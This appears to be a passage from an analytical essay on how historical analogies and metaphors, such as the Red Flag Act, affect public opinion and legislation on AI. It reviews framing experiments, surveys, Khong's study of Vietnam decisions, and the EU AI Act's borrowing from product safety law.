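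Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the neighbourhood watch option. They asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education, and 61.0 per cent chose patrols when crime was called a "beast", against 53.4 per cent when it was called a "virus". The gap between parties was much larger this time, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols.

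A small German study was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. But they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

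Political metaphors generally have small effects. Across 91 experiments with 34,783 people, they moved opinion by an average of 0.11 standard deviations compared with a plain message, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 54th. Changing a few words had almost no effect (0.04). Building the whole message around a metaphorical idea, such as covering an election as a contest of strategies, had a larger effect (0.22). An article that tells the whole red flag story is closer to those longer messages than to the single word "beast", so its effect might be about 0.22, though few if any of the experiments tested a story about an old law. The effect could also be larger outside the laboratory. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyse in political texts are typically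 more negative and extreme than those used in experiments.

Changing one's mind after hearing a comparison can be reasonable. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review that Thibodeau co-wrote, treats such effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information. Someone who learns that Parliament once limited cars to walking pace has learned something relevant to AI laws, if the history is accurate.

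### Comparisons and opinions about AI

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. They collected the answers in twelve separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, and discarded 276 that appeared to be written by a chatbot. Software grouped the remaining answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 main metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, and a search engine, at 9 per cent, while only 0.5 per cent of people called AI a thief.

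Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. None of the 20 metaphors is a medicine, an aircraft, a bank or a bomb. This may be because Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for how AI works. People asked how governments should treat AI might answer differently.

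People's metaphors for AI were related to their attitudes towards it. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the month of the survey together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust in AI. Adding the metaphors, and how warm, competent and human they made AI sound, raised this to 21 per cent. But the survey can't show that metaphors affect trust, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief. It also measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, not support for regulation.

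No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether different historical comparisons, such as the Red Flag Act or thalidomide, change support for AI rules. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of message. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad to 2,142 Americans, and the favourable version lowered support for regulation. A short text can evidently change opinions on AI rules, but this one made a claim about AI itself rather than a historical comparison.

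Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups run by a consultancy. Between two rounds, the researchers replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in their script with an account of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of the hack, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round seemed real in the second. Focus groups are weak evidence, and these did not test a historical comparison. Still, campaigners for AI rules may now persuade more people by citing a recent AI incident than a historical example such as a steamboat explosion.

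People can also accept the lesson of a historical comparison without accepting the policy conclusion drawn from it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of Americans by a University of Maryland research centre. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, which is the main lesson people draw from the Red Flag Act. Majorities in both parties still supported all five of the survey's proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

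A direct test would not be difficult. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) varied the text and pictures in a national online survey and asked about developing, funding and banning AI. Researchers could use the same design to show people the Red Flag Act, the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 or no history, and then ask about one bill. If the effect were as small as the average for political metaphors, each version would need about 1,300 readers. The researchers should also ask again some weeks later, because a brief change in opinion is unlikely to affect policy.

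### Whether leaders reason from history

Experiments on the public are a poor guide to how leaders respond to comparisons, because leaders know more about the subject and often already have a position. Many scholars have suspected that leaders choose a policy first and then find a comparison to justify it. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested this suspicion in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then send large ground forces to the South.

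Khong read declassified memos and meeting records and interviewed former officials. He looked at what officials said to one another because someone who only wants to justify a decision has less use for history in private than in speeches. He also worked out what each comparison implied about what was at stake, which options would succeed, whether they were morally right and what dangers they carried. He could then check whether a comparison favoured the option that President Johnson chose over the ones he rejected.

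Officials did use history in private, and Khong concluded that the Korean War influenced Johnson most. Its apparent lessons were that American troops could save a southern ally from a communist North, and that China would enter the war if the United States went too far, as it had in Korea in 1950. Together these lessons favour Johnson's choice to send troops but avoid the most drastic measures against North Vietnam. A general wish to contain communism explains the choice less well, because it would have justified harsher options too.

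Khong also found that officials reasoned badly from history, picking comparisons for surface resemblances and keeping them when colleagues pointed out differences. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memo arguing that South Vietnam was not Korea. He noted that the South Korean government had been stable and that the Korean War had begun with an open invasion across a border. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he lost the argument.

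The evidence from private meetings is not conclusive, because an adviser may bring up Korea to win over the others in the room. Johnson also had domestic reasons for a limited war in Vietnam, since a full mobilisation could have led Congress to block his social programmes. Even so, Khong makes a good case that comparisons helped to shape the decision. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI policy, and most of the records it would require are still closed to researchers.

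Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of 55 analogies for AI, published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines how a comparison brings some policies to mind and not others, before it changes any opinions or laws. Maas groups the analogies by whether they concern, for example, what AI is, how it works, how it relates to people or what it does to society, and notes what each one emphasises. Calling AI a black box makes people think of rules on explanation. Calling it an animal brings to mind the owner's liability for what it does, and calling it a weapon brings to mind arms control. But the same comparison can support opposite policies, since a government that sees AI as a weapon may decide to build more of it. The review is useful for noticing what a comparison leaves out, but it does not measure how often comparisons have affected laws.

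### What the EU AI Act took from product safety law

Lawmakers can borrow from an older field without making speeches about it. The European Union's AI Act, as Hatz mentions, draws on product safety law. For goods such as toys and lifts, EU law sets basic safety requirements. The manufacturer checks the product against them, sometimes with an outside body, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Decision No 768/2008/EC provides model articles for such laws, with bracketed gaps for the details. The AI Act cites that decision in its preamble and applies the same steps to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

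The table below compares the two texts on what a company must do when its product turns out to break the rules.

| | Model article R2 (2008) | Article 20 of the AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The manufacturer | The provider of a high-risk AI system |
| When | It has reason to believe that a product it has put on the market breaks the rules | It has reason to think the same of an AI system it has put on the market or into service |
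| How soon | Immediately | Immediately |
| What it must do | Correct the product, withdraw it or recall it | Correct the system, withdraw it, disable it or recall it |

The drafters plainly worked from the model. They added "disable", which makes more sense for software than for a toy.

The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to keep its single market working, and product rules are a standard way of using that power. Officials at the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, therefore had legal and practical reasons to model the Act on product rules, whatever they thought AI resembled. Their use of that model doesn't show that a comparison between AI and toys persuaded anyone.

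The template did not help with general-purpose models, because product law requires a product to be safe for its intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. The final Act has a chapter on them, which Parliament and the member states negotiated after ChatGPT's release. A model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Neither this threshold nor the disclosure rules in Article 50 has a counterpart in the model articles of 2008.

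### Tracing a comparison to a clause or a vote

To show that a comparison changed a clause, a researcher would first need to show that the drafters knew the comparison before they wrote the clause. Successive drafts, emails and memos could establish this. A detail that makes little sense for AI and is in the bill only because it was in the source would be strong evidence of influence. A copied mistake would be even stronger, just as a shared mistake suggests that one pupil copied from another.

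A historical comparison may have influenced the length of the proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws. Days before House Republicans proposed it, Ted Cruz incorrectly told a Senate hearing that the moratorium on internet taxes had lasted ten years, and they may have taken the number from him. They may instead have chosen ten years because the pause was part of a budget bill, and Congress estimates the cost of such bills over ten years. A draft from before the hearing that already said ten years would rule out Cruz's speech as the source.

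A comparison's effect on votes is harder to trace, because a legislator weighs many things and can only vote yes or no. Good evidence would be a member who announced a position, heard the comparison, changed sides and told colleagues at the time that the comparison was the reason. The researcher would also have to rule out a deal, a new poll or pressure from party leaders. Marsha Blackburn's turn against the pause, for example, could have come from her concern for children online or from the attacks on her compromise with Cruz. A memoir written years later is even weaker evidence, since people are often unaware of what influenced them, as the crime experiments suggest.

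An experiment on legislators would avoid these problems. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran one in 2008. Before a vote on a spending proposal, they sent a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's House of Representatives the results of a poll in their own districts. Those members then voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. An advocacy group could send every legislator the same briefing on an AI bill and add the red flag story to half of the copies. The group would need roughly 600 legislators in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of eight points, about the size of the effect in the two-option crime experiment. Congress, with 535 members, is too small, but the fifty state legislatures have more than 7,000 members.
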